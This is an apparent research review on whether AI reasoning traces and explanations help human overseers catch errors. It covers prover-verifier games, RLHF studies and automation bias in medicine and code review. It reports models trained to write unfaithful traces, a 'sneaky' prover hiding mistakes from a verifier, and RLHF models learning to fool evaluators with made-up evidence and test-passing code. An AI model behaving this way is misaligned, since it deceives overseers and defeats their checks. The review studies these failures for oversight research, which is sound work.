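A reasoning trace seems a better place to look for what produced an answer, since the model writes the trace before the answer. However, developers train models to write traces that lead to right answers, and these may not be the easiest for people to follow.

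In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained small models on four kinds of text: traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, summaries of those traces, explanations of them, and short traces built by a fixed rule so that every step was correct. The raw R1 traces produced the most accurate answers in all but one of the models. The short, correct traces produced the least accurate answers.

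People's ratings showed the opposite pattern. Four groups of 25 people rated the texts on a five-point scale, with each group rating one kind. The raw traces scored about 3.4 for how easy they were to understand and follow, the summaries scored about 4.5, and the short, correct traces scored higher still. People also found the raw traces much more mentally demanding than the summaries.

One question was whether the reasoning had any major gaps or missing steps. People who read the summaries were more likely to think nothing was missing than people who read the full traces (average ratings of 4.54 and 3.33), even though the summaries were made from those traces and contained less. These ratings measure impressions, not how many errors people caught, but they suggest that a smooth summary can seem more complete than the text it summarises.

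Bhambri and colleagues also trained models on traces that were deliberately wrong but ended in the right answer. On questions about who worked where and when, one small model got 63.9% right after this training, compared with 52.9% after training on correct traces. One question was where a man had also worked while he was employed at a university in 1965 and 1966. A model's trace cited a job he had held in 1959, but its answer was a museum where he worked from 1964 to 1975, which was correct. An overseer who judged the answer by the trace would have rejected a correct answer.

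The researchers had taught the models to write traces that don't support their answers, and on another set of questions, correct traces worked better than wrong ones. So the experiment shows that models can learn to do this, but not how often ordinary models do it.

A companion study, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), recommends keeping reasoning traces for the models' use and writing separate explanations for users. Those explanations would be easier to read, but this approach brings back the problem Jacovi and Goldberg describe, that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model's reasoning.

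### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

A good summary of a reasoning trace would keep the steps that led to the answer, but those steps are hard to identify by reading. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested 80 university graduates on traces for simple arithmetic problems. For each question, participants saw a trace with one target sentence and four earlier sentences marked. They had to pick which of the four, if removed, would make the model write something different in place of the target.

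Participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. A scientific background, experience with AI and extra time on a question made no significant difference. Even on questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was right only 40% of the time.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," which an editor would probably cut first. Removing a more obvious candidate, the earlier sentence that repeats the facts of the problem, including the 60 metres, made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the question.

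Someone could fail this demanding test and still be a good overseer. The researchers measured whether removing a sentence changed what the model wrote next, not whether it changed the answer. A reader who chose the sentence with the 60 metres had understood the arithmetic well enough to check it.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect on the answer itself. They had a model finish the same solution many times from different points in its trace and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is then

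importance = chance of reaching that answer after the step − chance before it

In a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first sentence had no effect, but the second raised the chance that the model would reach its final answer from about 52% to 94%. Because the sentences look alike, someone summarizing the trace would have had little reason to keep one and cut the other.

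Du and colleagues tested AI judges instead of people. Capable models were better than a simple baseline at finding the important steps in reasoning traces, but fell well short of the best possible score. A specially trained model came close to that score, but only on traces that ended in a wrong answer. This is encouraging for oversight, although a step that steers a model towards a wrong answer is not always the step that contains the mistake.

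Much of a reasoning trace may have no effect on the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the trace ends, and that the remaining steps leave it unchanged. A long passage of apparent double-checking may therefore reassure a reader even though the model tested nothing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning.

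These findings matter more to someone deciding whether to trust the system with the next thousand insurance claims, because that person needs to know what influences its decisions. An overseer checking a single claim only needs a reasoning step to compare with the policy.

### Linking a summary to its source

If each sentence of a summary links to the reasoning steps behind it, overseers can read the summary and check only the steps behind any sentence that looks doubtful. This could save a lot of time on traces that run to hundreds of steps, while keeping the full text available.

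No published experiment seems to test this directly. The nearest evidence comes from a study by Palod and colleagues, in which small groups judged answers slightly less well with a summary than with the full trace, but the difference may be due to chance.

However, most of Theta's users never opened the links, and people in the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues looked at less of the evidence when they also had an explanation. A linked summary might likewise make people feel less need to look at the source.

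Links also have to start from something in the summary. The two-sentence version of the insurance claim does not mention the age of the roof, so it has no sentence that would lead the overseer to step 4. A better summary would include the rules that the system considered and decided not to apply:

> The roof is 12 years old, so the policy's reduction for roofs more than 15 years old does not apply.

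Including the figure makes the summary longer and doesn't change the calculation, but it gives the overseer a number to compare with the policy. If the system had copied the figure from the claim form without recording it, neither a link nor an extra sentence would help.

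## Can models be trained to write explanations that people can check?

Editing an explanation can't restore a step that the model never wrote down, so some researchers try to train models to write checkable explanations. Training requires a score for every explanation the model produces, which is too many for people to check carefully. Readability formulas can handle that volume, but they don't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model to make that distinction and provide the scores.

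### A game between two models

The method is a version of the prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to school arithmetic problems with known answers. A much smaller model, the verifier, scores each solution by how likely it seems to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round has three steps:

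1. The verifier trains on a mix of right and wrong solutions, with the known answers as a guide, and learns to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again with fresh copies of both models.

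A trick that fools the verifier in one round becomes a training example in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find less obvious errors. One early problem was to find how many of 120 glasses of lemonade were left after Alex sold 60% of them. The sneaky prover wrote several paragraphs about the meaning of the word "lemonade" and never worked out the answer, 48, but the verifier still gave the solution a high score. By the third round, a sneaky solution about painting a flat had only one mistake, which was to give 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. That mistake raised the amount of paint to buy from three gallons to four, and each flatmate's share of the bill from $75 to $100.

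The two roles correspond to the two parts of checkability, completeness and soundness. Let x be a problem and π(x) the prover's solution. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if solution z reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1.

Completeness: for every x, correct(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1

Soundness: for every x and every prover π′ of the same class, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0

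In theory, a solution that fits the prover's role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, more convincing ones get higher rewards. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the prover can produce any solution, the game has a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness hold. Real models can't produce every solution, and training isn't guaranteed to reach the stable outcome.

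The reward that worked best in practice breaks the first rule. In the table, V′ is a solution's score minus the average score of the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role.

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, score above average | V′ | −V′ |
| Wrong, score above average | −V′ | V′ |
| Any solution with a score at or below average | −1 | −1 |

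A helpful prover therefore loses a point for a correct solution that the verifier doubts. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the two roles then developed different styles, which even a very small model could tell apart. They suspect that the verifier learned to recognize the styles and so didn't need to look for errors. People could also come to rely on style if an AI system's right and wrong answers usually looked different.

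### Forty-five seconds per solution

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and showed each contractor equal numbers of right and wrong ones. They left out four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements in all.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), some of the solutions came from a prover rewarded only for correct answers. It became very good at the problems but began solving each one in several ways within a single solution, and its writing eventually became almost unintelligible. People took longer to judge these solutions and made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from less heavily trained models. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener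 Soft Execution* (2026) reports a smaller effect in the same direction. Training for correctness alone took 2.1 points off an automated score for how easy reasoning traces were to follow.

People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds of the game. By the end, they judged them about as well as solutions from the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. But the helpful prover's performance improved only about half as much as that of a model trained for correctness alone. The researchers call this shortfall a legibility tax.

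So the game kept people from getting worse at judging solutions as the model improved, but it did not make them better than they had been at the start. This is still useful because developers usually want more accurate models.

Acceptance bias alone is unlikely to explain the results, because half the solutions were wrong and someone who accepted everything would have scored only 50%. The drop after correctness-only training is harder to interpret, because the contractors had to judge the whole solution, while the researchers counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right. Some of the extra mistakes may therefore have been contractors rejecting garbled solutions that had the right answer, which many supervisors would want an overseer to do.

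The evidence on deliberately deceptive solutions is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten people had a minute to judge each solution. Their accuracy fell in later rounds, perhaps because the sneaky prover's errors had become harder to spot. But they judged the rounds in order over a month, so they could also have become tired or careless. The researchers describe the pilot as potentially flawed, and it leaves open whether people can meet anything like the soundness condition.

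The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different instructions, so training that makes its honest explanations easier to check also gives it practice in hiding mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky solutions to train models that criticize other models' work.

The verifier has to be weaker than the prover, but not by too much. When the verifier had about one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, the prover produced long strings of filler about "useful notations" and "useful concepts". When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were often correct but hard to follow. The researchers suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they did not tune the training separately for each verifier size.

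### Rewarding whatever convinces

The game needs the right answers to calculate the rewards. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a much more convenient method. They removed the two roles and used the verifier's score as the whole reward, so a wrong solution received the same reward as an equally convincing right one.

The prover learned to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. In each round, the researchers stopped training once fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct, and then trained the verifier to recognize the failures. The prover mostly took longer to reach that point against later verifiers, and against some of the larger ones it never did. So rewarding persuasion can work for a while if the judge is hard to fool. But people were no better at judging the solutions from later rounds, although this result comes from the same flawed pilot.

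Much ordinary training resembles this version of the game. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model is trained to get high scores from it. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers because they sound good, the model can earn high scores for such answers.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to check a model's answers. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, and could see both the passage and the model's argument. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Training hardly improved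 the accuracy of the models' answers.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, from judgements of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, from chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, from passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

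The overall error rate rose in both cases, which suggests that the readers had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they had only become more willing to accept answers, they would have made more mistakes on wrong answers but fewer on right ones. Since about half the answers to the reading questions were right, the overall error rate would have changed little. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after the training, so they were not being lazy.

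Training affected readability differently in the two tasks. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their made-up evidence was more believable. The programs, however, became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. The students could not follow them and relied on running a few simple tests, which the model had learned to make its programs pass. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. People missed more errors in both tasks, so training a model to win approval can make its errors harder to catch whether its output becomes easier or harder to read.

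*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems with this training, based on an examination of the code. The software had cut the passages so short that an estimated 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that assigned the rewards never received the passage. Under these conditions, a model can learn to be persuasive but not to be right. The software had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

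Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three rows in the table, the one based on chatbot users' preferences. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model, and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had produced no gain. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the other two models.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that hiding the passage from the reward model simulates people who have no time to read it. The second point is reasonable, since real overseers often lack the source or the time to consult it, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer. The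 human results still show that training can produce arguments that fool careful readers, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens when a model has a fair chance of earning its reward by being right.

Wen's team also trained models with rewards for true correctness, and this raised people's acceptance of wrong answers much less. On the reading questions, the models' arguments were unconvincing, and people often said they were unsure. On the programming task, people's confidence became a better predictor of whether the program worked. So training only for correctness can have quite different effects from those it had on school arithmetic.

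Other studies suggest that approval training carries the same risk, though they did not count the errors that people catch. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating after such training, but the model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and misleading half-truths on a shopping task. Zhu and colleagues, who used language models as raters, found that explanations became less useful for spotting wrong arithmetic after preference training.

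### One model to solve, another to explain

The legibility tax may arise because the prover has to find the answer and make it checkable for the verifier in the same text. Kirchner's team suggested giving these two jobs to separate models, and Kim and Lee (2026) did so in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver for correctness alone. They then trained a second model, the translator, to turn the solver's work into a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the answer.

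This requires a different definition of completeness. In the original game, the prover has to be right every time. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the solution if its answer is right:

for every x, if correct(x, π(x)) = 1, then v(x, π(x)) = 1

A model can meet this definition and still get some problems wrong, as long as its mistakes are visible. That is closer to what an overseer needs, because oversight would be unnecessary if the model never made mistakes.

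On 1,024 arithmetic problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. Translation lost almost no accuracy because the translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. A prover that Kim and Lee trained with a game close to the original was right only 22.3% of the time.

The comparison probably makes the new method look better than it is. The ordinary prover had to write its checkable solution without first working the problem out, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have caused much of its poor performance. The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2, which was already old. Most importantly, no people judged the translations. The text became shorter and more structured, but layouts and summaries with those qualities have sometimes misled overseers as well as helped them.

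A translator must also explain the solver's wrong answers, and if it learned to make every answer look sound, it would encourage overreliance. The reward discourages this by penalizing the translator for making a wrong answer especially convincing, but that again depends on knowing the right answer during training.

The translation may not accurately describe how the solver worked. A possible advantage of using a separate translator is that it leaves the solver's reasoning trace unchanged for anyone who wants to inspect it. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training pressure on the trace could teach a model to hide its intentions.

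### Training on the decisions people make

The most direct approach is to reward a model for explanations that lead people to the right decision. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, on a task most people find hard: deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a social media post. The explanations were short lists of hints, such as a suggestion to look for neatly balanced phrases, and did not state a verdict.

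First, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions with hints from leading language models. They were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. The researchers used these decisions to train a simulator that predicts how people will respond to a given post and hint. They then trained a language model to write hints with the reward

r = log q

where q is the simulator's estimate of the chance that a reader will decide correctly. The logarithm makes hints that are likely to mislead especially costly.

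In the final experiment, 1,277 people made 14,789 decisions about new posts. Some saw no hints, while others saw hints from models the researchers had trained in different ways, including one trained on 18,891 choices people had made between pairs of hints.

| What the training rewarded | AI posts identified | Human posts mistaken for AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints shown | 45.4% | 45.0% | 0.01 |
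| Hints that people prefer | 45.0% | 37.0% | 0.21 |
| The model's own correct verdicts | 48.1% | 39.0% | 0.23 |
| Correct decisions by a simulated reader based on a language model | 48.2% | 38.2% | 0.26 |
| Correct decisions by a simulated reader based on people | 60.7% | 33.4% | 0.70 |

The d′ values are calculated from the other columns, using estimates from the paper's statistical model for the first row and raw percentages for the others. Hints trained on human decisions helped people identify more AI posts and mislabel fewer human posts as AI, so the gain did not come just from a change in how suspicious people were. Overall accuracy was about 64%. A second test asked people whether a speech in the US Congress came from a Democrat or a Republican. The result was similar, with accuracy of 61.7% for the trained hints and 51.2% for hints from an untrained model.

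People preferred the preference-trained hints to ordinary ones 62.2% of the time, but were right only about 54% of the time when they used them. When one hint for an AI-written post pointed towards AI and the other towards a human author, people preferred the correct hint 50.8% of the time, which is close to chance. They tended to prefer a hint that was at least 50 words longer than the other.

The row for the language-model reader gives a reason to be cautious about using models as substitutes for people. With the original hints, the model identified the author correctly 76.4% of the time, far more often than the volunteers did, probably because it could already recognize AI writing. Hints that work for such a reader may not help others. Kirchner's verifiers were much weaker than the prover, which may be why the benefits of training against them extended to people.

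Even the simulator based on real decisions overestimated how often people would be right when they saw hints trained to score well on it. It predicted 71.2%, but the actual figure was 63.7%. Its predictions for the other kinds of hint were not similarly inflated. The language model had presumably learned to exploit some of the simulator's errors, as the prover did when it only had to convince the verifier.

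This is the best evidence so far that training can improve people's decisions, but the people were not checking an AI system's answer. The hints worked largely by pointing them towards the correct answer. For AI-written posts, 81.4% of the hints trained on human decisions drew attention to signs of AI writing, compared with less than 40% for every other method. If the model misjudged a post, its hints would presumably steer people towards the same mistake. A model trained to give its own verdict was right 85.6% of the time, so people would have done better to copy that verdict than to use any of the hints. The experiment did not measure whether hints help people with the other 14.4% of cases, which are the ones where an overseer needs help.

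### When nobody knows the answer

All the successful methods depend on known answers. Researchers need them to teach the verifier which solutions are wrong and to reward the prover. Such answers are easy to find for school arithmetic, but overseers matter most where there is no answer key, such as in a disputed diagnosis or a forecast of a new policy's effects.

Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would also write checkable explanations in subjects without them. It might if it learned general habits, such as showing each calculation and stating which facts it relies on. They trained on only one collection of problems, so they could not test this. They also mention training on other signals, including whether a model's answers agree with one another and how convincing those answers are. But answers that agree can still be wrong, and their own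 experiment shows problems that can arise when a model is trained only to convince.

Soundness is also easier to achieve in arithmetic than in most subjects. If a solution ends in the wrong number, it must contain a false step, leave one out or misread the question, and a reader with enough time can find the problem. But an argument about a long document can be wrong even if every statement in it is true. Some of the models trained by Wen and colleagues defended wrong answers with real but selectively chosen quotations, and people found these errors hard to catch even when they had the passage. Some judgements may have no checkable explanation for a model to learn. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognizing a face, which people do easily but can't justify in words.

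The 45-second limit has a similar weakness as a stand-in for hard problems. The contractors could all have solved the arithmetic with more time, so a clearer solution let them do a familiar check faster. Someone judging work beyond their own ability may not know what to check, even with clear text and unlimited time.

Researchers could use problems with known answers to test whether training a model to write checkable explanations carries over to new subjects. They could train the model on arithmetic and programming, then have it explain its answers to questions about contracts or medical records that experts have already settled and that were not used in training. If people caught more of its wrong answers to those questions than they did before the training, without flagging more correct answers as wrong, the training would have carried over.

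## Do the results carry over to professional overseers?

Most people in the experiments on AI explanations were students or online workers, and for many of them, a third or more of the answers they judged were wrong. Cohen and colleagues, who had good results with law school questions, recruited mostly people with science and engineering backgrounds through university mailing lists, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). Their AI system got four in ten questions wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments with 3,132 people, for which the researchers picked questions on which the AI's advice would be wrong.

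Professional overseers usually know the subject better than these participants did, which should help them catch errors. But they also have a longer queue of answers to check and see far fewer errors, which may make them more likely to miss one.

### How much expertise protects

Experts resist wrong advice better than beginners, but they still follow some of it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on a standard scale and showed them a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system.

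| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to grade a mammogram correctly when the AI suggested the wrong grade, but they still failed more than half the time. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) that developers should rely on qualified experts to verify AI output instead of producing explanations after the fact. The mammogram results suggest that experts verify AI output much less reliably when they see the AI's answer first.

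*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., JAMA, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a bad model. The 457 participants were US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they were shown came from a reasonably accurate model and others from a model with a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly influenced the model. For the biased model, the highlights fell on areas that had little to do with the diagnosis.

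Without AI help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in that figure, in percentage points, with each kind of help.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, and the difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the explanations may have helped a little, but they clearly did not recover the full loss. Highlights on the wrong part of a lung scan were a clue that the model was biased, but perhaps the clinicians did not know how to read them or did not expect a model to fail in this way.

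### Written explanations in medicine

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations of an AI's chest X-ray findings with highlights on the image, which have no wording to simplify. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Such systems are most likely to help people with this level of training. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's finding alone, the finding with highlights, the finding with a written explanation, and the finding with both. The AI was right 70% of the time. Three experienced radiologists had rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained.

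When the AI was wrong, people who saw only a written explanation were less accurate than people who saw only highlights (by 6.2 percentage points) or both (by 7.3 points). Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. When the AI was right but its explanation contained many mistakes, people were more accurate with written explanations than with the other kinds, because they agreed with the AI anyway. Acceptance bias would produce this pattern, lowering accuracy when the AI is wrong and raising it when the AI is right.

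Kayser and colleagues call this overreliance, and the word fits, although the 6.2 and 7.3 points compare written explanations with other explanations. Compared with no explanation, the clearest harm came when the AI was wrong but the text contained mostly correct information, which made people 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI. A paragraph can describe the features of a lung accurately but name the wrong disease, and a reader who checks each statement against the image will find that most of them are correct.

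Adding highlights to the text changed this. When the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice (good explanations for right answers, poor ones for wrong answers), people who saw both text and highlights were 7.1 points more accurate than people who saw the text alone, and 6.3 points more accurate than people who saw neither. They took barely longer, at 43.1 seconds per X-ray compared with 42.8 for text alone. A likely reason is that readers can check the text against the highlights. If the text mentions fluid at the base of the left lung but the highlight is at the top of the right one, the reader can notice the mismatch and investigate.

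The doctors liked the written explanations best and the highlights least. They guessed that the model with highlights was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the underlying model was the same. The written explanations imitated sentences from radiologists' reports, so they were technical prose for trained readers. Nobody has shown that a plainer version would have made these doctors more or less careful.

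Other recent clinical studies found similar results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024) tested a system that described the features of a mole in dermatologists' own terms and marked where they were. The AI's diagnosis raised the accuracy of 116 dermatologists from about 66% to 72%. Adding the explanation brought it to 73%, which was not a significant further gain, but the explanation did raise their confidence and their trust in the system. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports a study in Nature Medicine in which primary care doctors and lay people judged images of skin lesions with various kinds of AI help, including text from a language model. In some situations, explanations did more harm than good.

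Training doctors to use AI does not remove the risk from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Doctors who got sound advice scored an average of 84.9%, while those who got deliberate errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. The trial varied whether the advice was right, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed.

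In Sweden, the MASAI trial assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening in which AI marked suspicious areas and helped decide how many radiologists read each scan. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other group, and false positives hardly rose. This is strong evidence for the whole system under real conditions. But MASAI did not compare ways of explaining the AI's findings or separately measure how often radiologists caught its mistakes, so it does not show whether more readable explanations help them catch errors.

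### Rejecting good ideas

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on deciding which early-stage ideas deserve a closer look. This job is more subjective than reading medical images, which have a correct diagnosis.

An experiment was run with MIT Solve, which holds competitions for projects with a social purpose and awards up to $1 million in funding a year. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 real entries to a health equity competition and made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject them. They made some decisions without AI help and others with a recommendation from GPT-4, either alone or with a written rationale. The kinds of help each screener got were assigned at random.

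With AI help, screeners were 19 percentage points more likely to make the choice the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. The rationales increased compliance but did not improve decisions more than a bare recommendation did. Lane and colleagues warn that the rationales may lead screeners to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

A later version of the paper is less favourable to explanations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that recommendations alone improved decision quality and rationales did not. People who saw rationales accepted more of the AI's rejections, "substantially increasing false negatives", meaning ideas that screeners turned down but an independent expert panel would have advanced. Rationales also reduced "productive overrides", the researchers' term for cases where a person correctly goes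 against the AI.

The main weakness of this measure is that it relies on an expert panel. Nobody knows which of the 48 projects would have succeeded, and experts often disagree about new ideas, so a "wrongly rejected" idea is just one that a few experts liked. Still, a screener who rejects more of the ideas that experts like is presumably doing the job worse, and an organization rarely discovers such mistakes because it has no further contact with the projects it rejects.

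An earlier draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), reports that the rationales had no clear effect when the AI rejected an entry on an objective criterion, which screeners could check against the application. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI 12 points more often when it gave a rationale. The rationales therefore increased deference mainly where screeners had less to check them against, as the experiments on verification would predict.

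In that draft, the effects were similar for the 72 experts and the 156 other screeners. But "expert" meant anyone affiliated with MIT Solve as an employee, sponsor or reviewer, who may know the competition well without knowing much about the medicine behind a given project. The result is therefore only weak evidence that deep subject knowledge offers no protection.

### Readable code and crowded queues

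Programmers have studied how readability affects error-finding for longer than AI researchers have, because people routinely check code for mistakes. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2017) asked 72 professional programmers to find defects in short pieces of code. The code always did the same thing, but its variables were named with full words, abbreviations or single letters. The programmers worked 19% faster with full words. This is close to the missing experiment on AI explanations, since only the wording changed and every participant had to find an error.

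*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (Schankin et al., 2018) reports a similar study with 88 Java developers. Longer, more descriptive names helped them find a mistake about 14% faster when it was in what the code did, but made no difference when it was a syntax error, such as a missing bracket. This suggests that clear wording helps when the reader has to understand the meaning to see the problem.

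Neither result shows that readable code leads people to catch more defects in ordinary reviews. Both studies measured speed, and the participants knew that each piece of code contained a defect. A reviewer at work doesn't know whether there is a defect and must also decide when to stop looking. Clear names can also be wrong, just as a fluent explanation can be false. For example, a variable called "total_after_tax" might hold the amount before tax. When Avidan and Feitelson (2017) replaced the variable names in real code with meaningless letters, nine professional developers understood three of the six samples just as well as with the original names, because the original names in those samples were poor or even misleading.

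The position of an error can also affect whether reviewers find it. In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan et al., 2022), 106 people reviewed a code change that covered several files. The odds of finding a defect were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first, presumably because people tire or feel they have done enough. Reviewers may therefore never reach some of the text, even if someone has made it readable.

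AI is giving reviewers more work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled. If the same people review twice as many changes in the same number of hours, they have half as long for each. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, but this is only partly reassuring, because a constant share of twice as many changes is twice as many reversals, and a company reverses only the mistakes that somebody notices.

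The pressure also exists outside software. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis of more than two million scientific preprints, which found that authors who adopted language models produced 23.7% to 89.3% more papers, depending on field and background. Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025) describes a survey of office workers in which people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. One respondent said they used AI to save time and "don't have much room to ponder over the result".

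Time pressure could make a readable explanation more useful to professional overseers than to laboratory volunteers, or it could make overseers more likely to use the explanation in place of a proper check. Experiments without a queue of work can't show which happens more often.

### When errors are rare

As an AI system improves, its overseer has fewer mistakes to catch. Research on visual search suggests that this rarity alone makes people miss a larger share of them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping pictures of other objects, much as airport screeners search luggage, and varied only how often a tool was present.

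| Images that contained a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

This is called the prevalence effect. People who rarely find anything give up sooner on each image and need stronger evidence before reporting a target. In later experiments, Wolfe's team found that false alarms fell along with detections, so most of the effect came from a shift in the threshold rather than a loss of discrimination (d′). In an overseer, that shift is acceptance bias, and it develops even when the AI gives no explanation.

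Fleck and Mitroff objected that many of these misses were slips, because after dozens of empty images in a row, people press "no" before they can stop themselves. When the researchers let participants correct their last response, the effect largely disappeared. This matters because an overseer can usually reopen a case. But in other experiments, people still missed rare targets that were harder to identify, even when they could correct themselves.

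Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, and they missed 12%. In that session, the radiologists also knew they were being tested, and no patient was waiting for a result. Even so, the gap is a reason not to assume that a detection rate from an experiment with many errors will hold at work.

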